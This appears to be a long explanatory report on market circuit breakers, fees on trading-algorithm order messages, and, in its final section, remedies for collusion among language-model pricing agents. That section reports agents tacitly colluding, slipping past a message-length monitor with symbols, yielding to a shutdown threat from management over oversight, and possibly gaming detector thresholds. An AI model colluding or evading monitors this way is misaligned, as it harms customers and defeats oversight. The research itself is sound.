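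Investors can also change their orders to avoid setting off a halt. The UK government's *Stock market circuit breakers* describes a model in which investors with private information split large orders into smaller ones. Dealers cannot tell these investors from ordinary customers, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices for small orders. Small investors then get worse prices even on days without a halt.

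### Four halts in March 2020

The US rule compares the S&P 500 index with its close on the previous day. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3.25 p.m. Exchanges chose these thresholds after the 2010 flash crash, when a 9% fall did not reach the old threshold of 10%.

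In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the index fell by 7% on four days. It never reached the second threshold.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group, made up of the exchanges and an industry regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. All 9,000-plus securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Total trading in the opening and reopening auctions about matched that in ordinary opening auctions in January, so the halts do not seem to have driven buyers and sellers away.

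The group's evidence on volatility is more mixed. Prices fluctuated more on the four days than on other days that spring, and the fluctuations subsided soon after trading resumed. The report concludes that volatility returned to about its January level, before the crisis, but its detailed analysis shows this mainly for exchange-traded funds. Other shares settled at about the same volatility as on the other turbulent days. Volatility might also have subsided without a halt, as it often does after the first minutes of trading.

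*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes around the halts with changes in a comparison group. Immediately after trading resumed, volatility was higher and the spread, the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell, was wider. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. The results fit the argument that a pause gives buyers time to arrive, although those who traded in the first minutes paid more to do so.

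It is harder to tell whether there was a magnet effect in March 2020. The Working Group rejected the idea because the index kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%. This is weak evidence because the magnet effect concerns how quickly prices approach a threshold, not where they go afterwards. The group also had slightly better evidence. On 11 March the index fell by 6.07% and then rose again without reaching 7%. On 18 March, just before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was about the same as in January for most types of security.

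Three of the four halts are of little use for testing the effect because they came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold in one second. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents stock exchanges, reports from trade and quote data that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* covers a longer period, using S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the market approached the threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold, as the model predicts. However, steep falls usually bring higher volatility with or without a circuit breaker. The index also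 fell by 6% or more on only five days in the period, all in March 2020, so the evidence from very close to the threshold comes from a single crisis.

Another hard limit had caused some of the selling pressure on those mornings. Outside normal trading hours, futures on the S&P 500 could not fall by more than 5%. They hit this limit before the halts of 9, 12 and 16 March, so investors who wanted to sell at a lower price had to wait for the stock market to open or find something else to trade. Before the opening, the price of the largest fund that tracks the index moved by as much as 10%.

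Stopping linked markets at the same moment also proved difficult. The futures exchange halted trading by hand about a minute after each threshold was crossed, and investors traded some 4,400 contracts in those minutes. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts had begun. Halting a single share can also spread problems to related shares that are still trading, as Cui and Gozluklu (2016) found in *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of an earlier US program of single-share halts.

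### Why the outcomes differed

In the United States, an investor who could not sell during the first halt would almost certainly have another chance 15 minutes later. After the first halt, the index had to fall another six percentage points to cause a second short halt, and 13 points beyond the first halt to close the market. In China, two more points after the first halt were enough to close the market. The fear of being locked in, which drives the magnet effect, was therefore much more reasonable in China.

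China's thresholds were also tighter relative to normal price movements. Since 1962 the S&P 500 had fallen by 7% during a day only 16 times, including the four days in March 2020. The CSI 300 had moved by 5% on 20 days in one summer. Hui Chen, one of the economists who developed the model, told Vereckey that China should have set a wider band than the United States because its market is more volatile. Investors are near a tight threshold more often, even though it looks more protective.

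Other differences make it hard to credit the design of the rules alone. Many Chinese investors were individuals who had borrowed to buy shares. The US central bank cut interest rates to nearly zero during the crisis and announced emergency lending, which probably supported prices more than an hour of halts did. US traders also had time to learn the reopening procedures. The Working Group notes that some were unsure of them at the first halt and that shares reopened fastest after the fourth.

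Without a counterfactual, nobody can tell how much either rule affected the outcome. Halts occur only on days when prices are already falling sharply, so comparing those days with calmer ones would make even a useful circuit breaker look harmful. Comparing the minutes before and after a halt can overstate its benefit, because panic often fades by itself. A good comparison would need two similar markets in the same crisis, only one of which had a circuit breaker, but shares in the same country trade under the same rule and react to one another.

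The lost trading time is easier to estimate. The four US halts took up one of the market's 26 normal trading hours on those days. Even if Hui Chen is right that the market showed no obvious dysfunction and would probably have been fine without them, they did little direct harm. China's rule closed the markets for a third of their normal hours, and prices fell both before and after the first halt.

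### Softer ways to slow a market

An exchange can replace a complete stop with an auction, gathering orders for a few minutes and then trading at the price that matches the most buyers and sellers. US exchanges already end their halts this way. In March 2020, some of them also set a band of acceptable auction prices. If the auction price fell outside the band, the exchange extended the auction and widened the band instead of reopening at a price that might be wrong. The Working Group found that exchange-traded funds with this arrangement were less likely to be paused again within 30 minutes. The funds with and without it were listed on different exchanges and may have differed in other ways, but Nasdaq, which had not used the arrangement, later adopted it.

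Widening the thresholds is simpler. In 2016 a US advisory committee proposed raising the first one from 7% to 10%, partly because of the halts in China. The Working Group saw no need for this after 2020. But on the advice of an earlier task force of regulators and industry representatives, the futures exchange widened its overnight limit from 5% to 7%, with temporary limits at 3.5%, and agreed to reopen futures five minutes before shares after a halt. This gives investors some idea of where shares will reopen. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* suggests going further and resetting the reference price, from which the exchange measures the next fall. Optiver is a trading firm and benefits when markets stay open, but that alone is not a reason to reject the proposal.

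A halt could also depend on something other than the size of the price fall. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, consider a halt that begins when volatility becomes too high. Hui Chen recommends basing halts on direct signs of disorderly trading, which would have allowed the market to keep falling in March 2020 as long as buyers and sellers could still find each other. But investors may not know when to expect such a halt. Winkelmann (2025) found that interruptions to futures trading delay price adjustment and lead to overshooting, and describes this as a trade-off between keeping rules simple and transparent and letting prices reflect news.

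An incentive-based rule would keep the market open but charge sellers during a steep fall. Suppose the fund in the earlier example owns shares worth $20 each and has a 50% chance of facing a 0.5% charge on sales in the second hour. Splitting its sale would cost $500 plus an average charge of $250, still less than the $1,000 cost of selling everything at once. The fund would have no reason to hurry, because it could still sell later. But if the charge were above 1%, selling everything immediately would be cheaper than making two equal sales, and the magnet effect would return.

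A charge would also give buyers no extra time to gather information, and investors whose lenders were demanding repayment would have to pay it and sell anyway. None of the studies of 2016 or 2020 tests such a charge, so the case for it is theoretical, whereas short halts with widely spaced thresholds were used in one severe crisis without obvious damage.

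## Limits and fees on order messages from trading algorithms

Besides halting whole markets, exchanges and regulators have tried to restrain particular traders by limiting or charging for their orders. The agents here are trading algorithms and the firms that run them, some of which send dozens of orders for every trade they make. In 2012, Oslo, Milan and Canada each introduced fees on these orders. Afterwards, trading became more expensive in Canada and large orders became harder to fill in Milan, while there was no clear change in Oslo.

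### Why algorithms cancel most of their orders

A market maker offers to buy and sell a share and earns the spread between the two prices. For example, its program might offer to buy at €9.99 and sell at €10.01. If news then makes the share worth €10.05, a trader who reacts before the program does can buy at €10.01 and gain four cents a share at the program's expense. To avoid this, the program cancels both orders and sends new ones at €10.04 and €10.06. It may repeat this many times before anyone trades with it.

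In *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) identified 94 of 3,516 trader IDs on the Toronto Stock Exchange as the heaviest senders of messages, which include new orders, changes, cancellations and trades. These 94 sent about 82% of all messages. On average, each sent 250,000 messages and made 5,000 trades a day, or 50 messages per trade. Only about 3% of the volume they offered traded, yet nearly half of all transactions filled a waiting order that one of them had posted.

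Other investors depend on market makers for liquidity, the ability to trade quickly and cheaply. Two common measures of liquidity are the spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and the depth, which is the value of the shares on offer at those prices. A market maker that can update its orders quickly runs less risk of trading at an outdated price, so it can offer a narrower spread and place larger orders.

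Regulators worried about both the number of messages and their purpose. In June 2012 the head of Consob, Italy's market regulator, told a Senate committee that the growing number of orders could strain trading systems, and that orders cancelled at high speed could give a misleading picture of market depth. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, describe two of the suspected tricks: quote stuffing, which floods other firms' systems with orders and cancellations, and spoofing, which uses orders the sender never means to fulfil. No one knows how common these tricks are. Friederich and Payne knew of only three successful prosecutions of high-frequency firms, but such conduct is hard to detect.

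Honest messages also impose costs on exchanges and other traders, who must pay for the computers and bandwidth to handle them all, while each message costs its sender almost nothing. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017) compares this to road congestion, which economists would normally tackle with a charge.

### Seventy messages per trade

The order-to-trade ratio is the number of order messages a trader sends divided by the number of trades it makes. Oslo charged NOK 0.05 (about 0.7 euro cents) for each message above a ratio of 70. A trader that made 100 trades could therefore send 7,000 messages without paying the fee. If it sent 8,000, it would owe NOK 50 for the extra 1,000.

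Such a threshold charge combines a limit with an incentive. Messages are free up to the threshold, so the trader has no reason to economise on them. Beyond it, the trader pays a fee for each message but can still send any that are worth more than the fee.

The ratio of messages to trades does not cap the total number of messages, because a trader who makes more trades can send more messages free. A trader with 1,000 trades, for example, can send 70,000. The ratio also does not limit speed, since messages count the same whether they arrive over a month or within a second, although only the one-second burst could overload a system.

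| | Oslo | Milan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (2012) | 1 September | 2 April | 1 April |
| Charge | NOK 0.05 per message above 70 per trade | €0.01 to €0.025 per order above 100 per trade, up to €1,000 a day | About $0.00022 per message, with no free allowance |
| Ratio calculated | Monthly | Daily | No ratio |
| Exemptions | Orders left unchanged for over a second; changes that improve price or size | None | Some for registered market makers |
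| Comparison | Shares with high and low ratios; the same shares on rival exchanges | 51 Italian shares and 51 similar ones elsewhere | March and April, with no unaffected group |
| Messages | Lower ratios among the heaviest senders | Lower average ratio, but no clear fall in total | Down about 30% |
| Spreads | No clear change | No clear change | Up 9% |
| Depth | No clear change | Down about 20% at the best prices | No sign of a fall |

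### Oslo: a fee that nobody paid

Oslo's exchange designed its fee to spare market makers. When a market maker raises both its prices, only its new offer to sell counts towards the ratio, because its new offer to buy is an improvement. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this exempts about half of a market maker's updates. It could therefore send some 140 messages per trade before paying the fee, and more if some of its orders lasted over a second.

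The researchers compared shares whose ratio had exceeded 50 on at least one day between January and April with shares whose ratio had not. From May to September, the ratio fell by 11 more in the first group than in the second, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Spreads and depth did not change significantly either. There was little sign that traders moved to rival exchanges. If anything, spreads in Oslo narrowed compared with those for the same shares elsewhere.

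According to the exchange, no trader had yet paid the fee when Jørgensen and colleagues wrote their paper. Either traders had adapted or the threshold was too high to affect them. Jørgensen and colleagues favour the first explanation. In May, there were 64 cases in which a trader's ratio in a particular share was above 50. By September, these ratios had fallen by 36% on average, while lower ones had risen. But extreme values tend to move back towards the average even without a fee. The researchers also counted messages that the exchange exempted, so a trader could have a measured ratio well above 70 and owe nothing.

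The other test gives weaker support than the paper suggests. A trader who starts a month with a high ratio would be expected to cut back in the second half to avoid the fee. In September, ratios that had started above 50 fell by only 3% on average, and the median did not change.

### Milan: the same spread, fewer shares behind it

Milan's rule came at the regulator's request and counted every order. It also calculated the ratio of orders to trades daily, which penalizes traders whose activity varies. Suppose a firm makes 100 trades a day and has a ratio of 50 on 19 days and 150 on one day. Its monthly average is 55, but Milan would charge it €50 for the one day. For the busiest firms, however, the daily maximum weakened the incentive to send fewer orders. A firm with 1,000 trades reaches the €1,000 maximum at 200,000 orders and pays nothing for further orders that day.

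Friederich and Payne matched the Italian shares with French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Belgian ones, and followed both groups for two months before and after the fee began. The published version of their study found no significant change in spreads, although Jørgensen and colleagues cite the study as finding a 15% increase. Depth fell by about 20% at the best prices and 30% across the five best price levels, though the estimates imply falls of about 16% and 22% relative to the Italian shares' own earlier depth. Trades also moved prices about 45% more. Someone buying 50,000 shares would have used up those available at the best price sooner, while the change would hardly have affected someone buying 100.

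Little of the lost depth moved to other exchanges. Milan's share of trading in the Italian stocks fell from about 82% to 79%, but the combined depth on all exchanges also fell.

How far the fee reduced messages is less clear. Friederich and Payne report a Consob study in which the average daily ratio of orders to trades fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less. In their own data, updates to the five best price levels rose in Milan that spring, though by less than in the comparison shares. A few extreme firms may explain the discrepancy. Only seven of about 90 firms had averaged more than 100 orders per trade, and one had averaged 1,947. If Consob averaged across firms, that firm alone would have added about 22 to the average, which could therefore drop sharply without much change in total traffic.

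Another study of Milan, *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, examined liquidity and volatility from 2011 to 2013 and found that the fee had no meaningful impact on either. Whether the fee reduced depth is therefore disputed.

### Canada: a tiny charge and a large reaction

IIROC, the Canadian industry's regulator, used to recover its costs through charges on trading alone. *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that it added a charge for messages so that its fees would better reflect what drove those costs. The charge fell mainly on a small group. *HFT Impact Assessed* (Flanagan, 2013) reports IIROC's finding that 11% of traders sent 94% of order messages.

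Malinova and colleagues found that messages fell by about 30% from March to April and spreads widened by 9%. Average depth at the best prices was about $39,000 in March and $42,000 in April.

The fees were too small to explain the wider spreads directly. For a typical trade of 200 shares, 50 messages cost 1.1 cents. IIROC's charge for the trade itself also rose, from roughly 2.2 cents to 5.5 cents. Together, the message fee and the higher trade charge added 4.4 cents, or about 0.02 cents a share. On a $24 share, the distance from the middle of the spread to the best price grew by about 0.14 cents, seven times the added fees per share.

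Malinova and colleagues argue that market makers updated their orders less often and widened their spreads to cover the greater risk of trading at outdated prices. Uncertainty about the fee may have made traders especially cautious, because each trader's bill depended on its share of all messages in the market, which it could not know in advance.

This comparison is the weakest of the three because every Canadian share became subject to the new fees at the same time. The value of trading also fell by about a quarter between March and April, and spreads can widen in a quieter market even without a new fee. However, Malinova and colleagues cite a later study by Lepone and Sacco, which covered 19 months on a smaller Canadian exchange and also found wider spreads.

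Researchers disagree about which investors bore the cost. In the 2013 version of the Canadian study, institutions paid wider spreads. Retail investors (members of the public) did not, but they earned less on orders they left waiting. A revised abstract, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, reports that retail investors paid spreads 9% wider and that trading costs rose by almost 29% for institutions using orders that execute immediately. By contrast, in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) found that institutional trades moved prices less after the change, even though spreads widened. Their follow-up, *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (2020), concludes that small trades by uninformed investors became more expensive and large trades by informed investors became cheaper.

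### Why the results differ

The exemptions are one likely reason. Oslo charged mainly for short-lived orders that did not improve on earlier ones, Milan charged for every kind of order, and Canada's exemptions did not cover the informal high-frequency market makers.

A small charge can change a market maker's behaviour because many updates are each worth very little. Suppose a program is offering 1,000 shares at five cents below their new value, so it will lose €50 if someone buys them. If the chance of this happening before the next update is one in 1,000, updating now saves five cents on average, more than Milan's charge of one cent. If the chance is one in 10,000, updating saves only half a cent, so the program will leave the old offer in place or protect itself by offering fewer shares from the start. Orders far from the best price rarely trade, so they earn little to cover the charges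 for updating them. This fits the larger fall in depth at those prices.

The American exchange Direct Edge had a similar experience. In June 2012 it introduced a penalty for firms with a monthly ratio above 100, then scrapped it three months later. According to Friederich and Payne, the exchange told regulators that the penalty might have discouraged traders from posting orders at several prices in less active shares. Direct Edge earned money from trading and had its own reasons to welcome more orders, but it had also chosen to introduce the penalty.

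Pressure from regulators may have mattered more than the fee. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few Italian firms above the threshold feared tougher measures if they did not cut back. Fee revenue fell almost to zero, even though €1,000 a day was not much for such firms. American credit-card issuers had reacted similarly in 1991 to the threat of a federal rate cap.

Oslo's good result may have come from the exemptions protecting liquidity, in which case other exchanges can copy them. But the threshold may instead have been too high to constrain traders. The result would then show only that a rule does little harm when hardly anyone has to change their behaviour.

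### Meeting the ratio with small trades

A trader can lower its ratio by making more trades instead of sending fewer messages. A trader with 8,000 messages and 100 trades could get below 70 by making 15 more trades, each requiring one more order (8,015 ÷ 115 = 69.7). The exchange would receive slightly more traffic than before and collect no fee.

Oslo made this harder by ignoring executed orders worth less than NOK 500 and counting an order that trades in several pieces only once. The 15 trades must therefore be worth at least NOK 7,500 in total. In shares of the largest quarter of Oslo companies, buyers and sellers paid about 0.15% of a trade's value, measured from the middle of the spread, so the extra trades would cost about NOK 11, plus any trading fees, and save NOK 50. In the smallest quarter, they would cost about NOK 99, so paying the fee would be cheaper. The tactic would be pointless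 in Canada, which had no ratio to meet and where each extra trade increased the fees.

None of the studies found traders padding their trade counts. In Milan, the average trade became smaller relative to the comparison shares, as it would if traders were padding. But the number of trades also fell, and Friederich and Payne suggest that traders split their orders because depth had fallen. They could not identify individual firms, so they could not rule out padding by a few. In Oslo, a 2016 draft by Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found that the average order became larger, whereas padding would have made it smaller.

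### What a charge allows that a cap does not

None of these rules was a strict cap, so they provide no direct test of a cap against a charge. The argument for a charge is strongest on days with a lot of news. Under a strict cap of 70 messages per trade, a market maker that had used up its allowance could not withdraw an outdated offer. Even if the exchange exempted cancellations, the market maker could not replace the offer, and other investors would lose someone to trade with. Under Oslo's rule, it could withdraw and replace the offer for less than two euro cents.

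Traders seem to have treated the threshold charges much like limits, since Oslo collected nothing and Milan almost nothing. When nobody pays a charge, the exchange also learns little about what the unsent messages were worth. Canada's charge applied from the first message and raised money, but spreads also rose most clearly after it took effect.

The Canadian and Milanese results are evidence against charging for every kind of message, not just against charging too much. Under such a fee, a market maker correcting its prices pays the same per message as a manipulator flooding the system. Charging only for very short-lived orders, as Oslo did, targets suspect traffic better. To reduce overload, an exchange could instead charge more in the busiest seconds, but that is also when market makers most need to update their prices.

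### The European rules

The European Union chose a limit. Friederich and Payne quote the 2011 proposal for its current trading law, MiFID II, which would require exchanges to have systems "to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions". The law has applied since January 2018, and *RTS 9* (2015), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, is the draft of the detailed standard on the ratio. If 100 of 7,000 orders trade, the ratio is 69, because it leaves out executed orders; counting all orders would give 70. Each exchange sets its own maximum.

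In a 2021 review, ESMA proposed setting the ratio by asset class. FESE (2021), which represents European exchanges, opposed this as a one-size-fits-all approach. ESMA's final report found no fundamental problems with the EU's rules on algorithmic trading overall, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021). ESMA's guidance for supervisors, summarised in JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, defines algorithmic trading broadly. It includes orders for which a program sets just one parameter, such as the price, even if a person is also involved. Published evidence on how a ratio affects liquidity still comes mainly from the 2012 rules.

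## Bans and penalties for language-model pricing agents

A stock exchange can charge a trading algorithm for each message it sends. Collusion is harder to charge for, because two sellers can keep prices high without doing anything an inspector could count. Researchers have simulated markets in which language models choose prices or production for firms, and have tried to make the models compete by using written bans, warnings, fines, damages and an extra seller. Penalties that cut the agents' profits worked more consistently than instructions did, although one short instruction pushed prices almost down to cost.

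### Why an agent might not undercut its rival

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built the experiment that several later ones copy. Two copies of GPT-4 each set the price of one seller's product. Seller i's share of the customers is

exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 stands for people who buy from neither. A seller that charges slightly more than its rival therefore loses some customers but not all of them. Each unit costs $1 to supply. The competitive benchmark is $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about $1.92.

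With 100 potential customers, each seller earns about $34 a round if both charge $1.92 and $22 if both charge $1.47. A seller that drops its price from $1.92 to $1.66 while its rival stays at $1.92 earns $41 in that round. If the rival responds and both end up at $1.47, the seller that cut its price first has gained $7 once and loses $12 in every later round. The sellers can work this out without exchanging messages because each can see the other's past prices.

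The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, for 300 rounds per run. Both prompts instructed the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The cautious prompt also instructed it to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The aggressive prompt included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark with both prompts, but they were higher with the cautious one, sometimes above the monopoly price.

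To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and let the runs continue. Prices rose. The evidence that agents retaliate is weaker. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) quotes figures showing that an agent with the cautious prompt responded to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price by about 1 cent in the next round, which would do little to deter a rival from undercutting it.

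Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether sellers retaliate against price cuts. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the original market. Even a seller that maximizes only current profit matches roughly 30–40% of a rival's cut, so they looked for a larger response. Of nine prompted models, only GPT-5.2 responded more strongly. It matched the full cut, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

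Many of the other models seemed to follow crude rules. Multiplying every amount of money by ten should not change prices relative to the benchmarks, but with one prompt it did for six out of seven model set-ups. The agents' notes were a poor guide to what they did, since several models wrote about price wars but never started one.

Training can accidentally teach a model to enforce high prices by responding to a rival's price cuts. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that copied its last price. The model learned to keep its price high, but not to respond to cuts. When they trained the same model against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. Pairs of models trained either way charged twice their cost and earned almost the same profits. Only the models trained against the undercutting rival responded to a 10% cut, and their response made the cut unprofitable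 in just four of nine training runs.

The choice of remedy depends on these differences. A penalty can outweigh what a seller gains from a high price, but some agents gain nothing from charging one. Before training, the small model charged so much that it earned 13% of the competitive profit, so its owner would have a strong reason to fix it even without a regulator.

### A written ban and a ladder of penalties

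Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a ban with penalties in markets where two firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. If the firms together make Q units of a product, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars. Firm 1 can make a unit of product A for $40 and a unit of product B for $50, while firm 2's costs are reversed.

At the competitive benchmark, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm instead stops making its costlier product and makes 60 units of the cheaper one, prices rise to $70 and each earns $1,800. The firms can divide the market this way without an agreement if each notices that the other has stopped making its costlier product and doesn't take advantage of it.

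The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired each model with a copy of itself and with each of the other two, and ran each of the six pairings 15 times under every regime. The first regime had no rule. Under the second, every prompt included a notice that prohibited coordinating production, dividing up products and restricting output. The notice also warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but a firm that ignored it faced no consequences.

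Under the third regime, a program checked the public record of production for four patterns:

- both firms changing their output sharply in the same direction;
- their quantities staying very similar for several rounds;
- one firm dominating a product;
- a firm concentrating on one product.

The first detection brought a warning. Later detections brought fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that persisted could be suspended, which forced its production to zero for a fixed period such as five rounds. Two clean rounds earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level. Every round, each firm received a notice stating its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

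The collusion score runs from 0 to 4 and depends on how specialised the firms are and how concentrated each product's market is. At the competitive benchmark, a firm puts 64% of its output into its cheaper product. A run counts as severe collusion if, for example, one firm puts more than about 84% of its output into its cheaper product.

| Sellers | No rule | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
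| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All 90 runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

Penalties lowered the score in all six configurations. The ban helped noticeably with two Grok agents, made two GPT-5 Mini agents worse, and had little effect elsewhere.

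The ban was an instruction that nobody enforced, so its poor result is not evidence against hard limits. The same experiment did include a hard limit on production, because the software rejected any plan for a firm to make more than 100 units a round. The researchers did not test a comparable limit on market division, such as rejecting any plan that put more than 80% of output into one product.

Deterrence explains only part of the penalties' effect. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for deterrence as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a penalty, S its size and Δπ the gain from colluding. Dividing the market gains a firm $356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it deters only if the firm expects to be fined at least 57% of the time. For a 100% fine, the threshold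 is 20%. The agents had to learn these odds, and many paid several fines before they changed course.

### Satisfying the detector while keeping prices high

The collusion score measures specialisation and concentration, which are also two of the four patterns that led to fines, so firms that are fined until they diversify will score well on diversification. It is less clear whether customers benefited, because the main results cover market structure and profits but not prices. Total profits fell by 16%, partly because of the fines themselves.

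Suppose firm 1 makes 35 units of A and 25 of B, and firm 2 does the reverse. The firms are less specialised than at the competitive benchmark, so their collusion score is zero. But they make only 60 units of each product, so the price is $70, as high as if they had divided the market completely. Each earns $1,550, more than the $1,444 it would earn at the competitive benchmark. The check for similar quantities might detect this, depending on its threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

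This form of gaming would be worse for society than the open collusion it replaced. Customers would pay the same price, but 25 units of each product would come from the firm with the higher cost. That would add 50 × $10 = $500 in production costs each round without benefiting anyone.

The comparison between the regimes also doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Firms that faced fines received new advice every round to diversify across products, while firms under the ban saw the same notice throughout. A version with the advice but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

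### An instruction that worked too well

A written ban worked in a different experiment. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the pricing market described above and told GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The average price charged by two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04, four cents above cost. Each average comes from only five runs, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

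GPT-5 Mini is the same model that colluded more under the written ban in the production experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that the instruction has an obvious meaning in a pricing market, where an agent can obey by charging less. In the production market, a firm that concentrates on what it makes most cheaply seems to be doing ordinary business. The notice there also included an instruction to maximise the agent's own firm's profit.

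At $1.04, each seller earns about $2 a round, compared with $22 at the competitive benchmark. These low prices help customers in the short run, but a firm with rent and wages to pay could not survive on them. Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms would choose to write such a prompt, or that authorities could check whether they had. A regulator could require the wording, but the firm would still control the rest of the prompt.

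The effect of a penalty can depend heavily on what else the prompt contains. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five buyers and five sellers traded metal for 30 rounds. A unit cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers could message one another. In some sessions, their prompt included a warning that sellers caught colluding would lose their trading licence. In some sessions, the chief executive warned in a message that the agent would be shut down unless it kept healthy profit margins. The table gives the average price at which GPT-4.1 sellers traded.

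| | No message from the chief executive | Message from the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $90.52 | $96.26 |
| Oversight | $86.24 | $96.16 |

Oversight lowered prices by about $4 when sellers were under no other pressure, but by almost nothing when the chief executive was demanding high margins. When threatened by both, the agents responded to the threat from their employer. Management was also tracking the price of each agent's trades, so a seller had reason to hold out for a high price even without colluding.

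The overseer was a second language model that read the sellers' messages. When it found strong signs of collusion, it limited every seller to five characters per message. The sellers could not exceed this limit, but they kept trying to coordinate by sending single symbols, such as a downward arrow to suggest lower prices.

High prices also led to fewer trades. Dividing sellers' total profit by their profit per trade suggests that the chief executive's message roughly halved the number of trades. Each missed trade wasted $20 of value. The total loss is uncertain because profits varied widely between sessions. Sellers who charged more did not clearly earn more.

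### Damages that grow with the overcharge

Garra tested a warning, a financial penalty and an extra seller in the same pricing market, using a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The baseline had 21 runs per prompt, each lasting 300 rounds. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark in 76% of runs with the cautious prompt and 29% with the aggressive one, so collusion was weaker than with GPT-4. Each remedy had seven runs per prompt. The table compares average prices over the last 50 rounds of these runs with those from the seven baseline runs that used the same currency scale.

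| Remedy | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt | Competitive benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Extra seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.39 |

The warning was two sentences saying that an antitrust regulator might intervene. When added to the cautious prompt, it lowered the price by 15 cents, but six of the seven runs still ended above the benchmark. With damages, three of seven runs ended above it.

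The damages follow an idea from the economist Joseph Harrington. Each round, a program calculates a firm's overcharge by multiplying the number of units it sells by how far its price exceeds $1.47. The program adds 15% of the overcharge to a running total, which otherwise shrinks by 10% a round. The firm then pays the total multiplied by the chance of detection. That chance starts at 2% and reaches 66% once both firms have charged the monopoly price for 25 rounds.

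A fixed fine gives firms a different incentive. Suppose it costs each colluding firm an average of $5 a round, whatever price they collude on. The next table shows each firm's profit per round when both keep charging the same price.

| Price | No penalty | Fixed fine | Damages under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $22.2 | $22.2 | $22.2 |
| $1.65 | $28.9 | $23.9 | $26.9 |
| $1.92 | $33.7 | $28.7 | $17.7 |

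With the fixed fine, the firms still earn the most at $1.92. The fine makes collusion less attractive, and a fine of $12 would make it unprofitable, but firms that collude anyway have no reason to lower their price. In Harrington's model, fixed fines alone also leave a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages lower it. The last few cents of overcharge add the most to expected damages, because both the amount owed and the chance of detection rise with the price.

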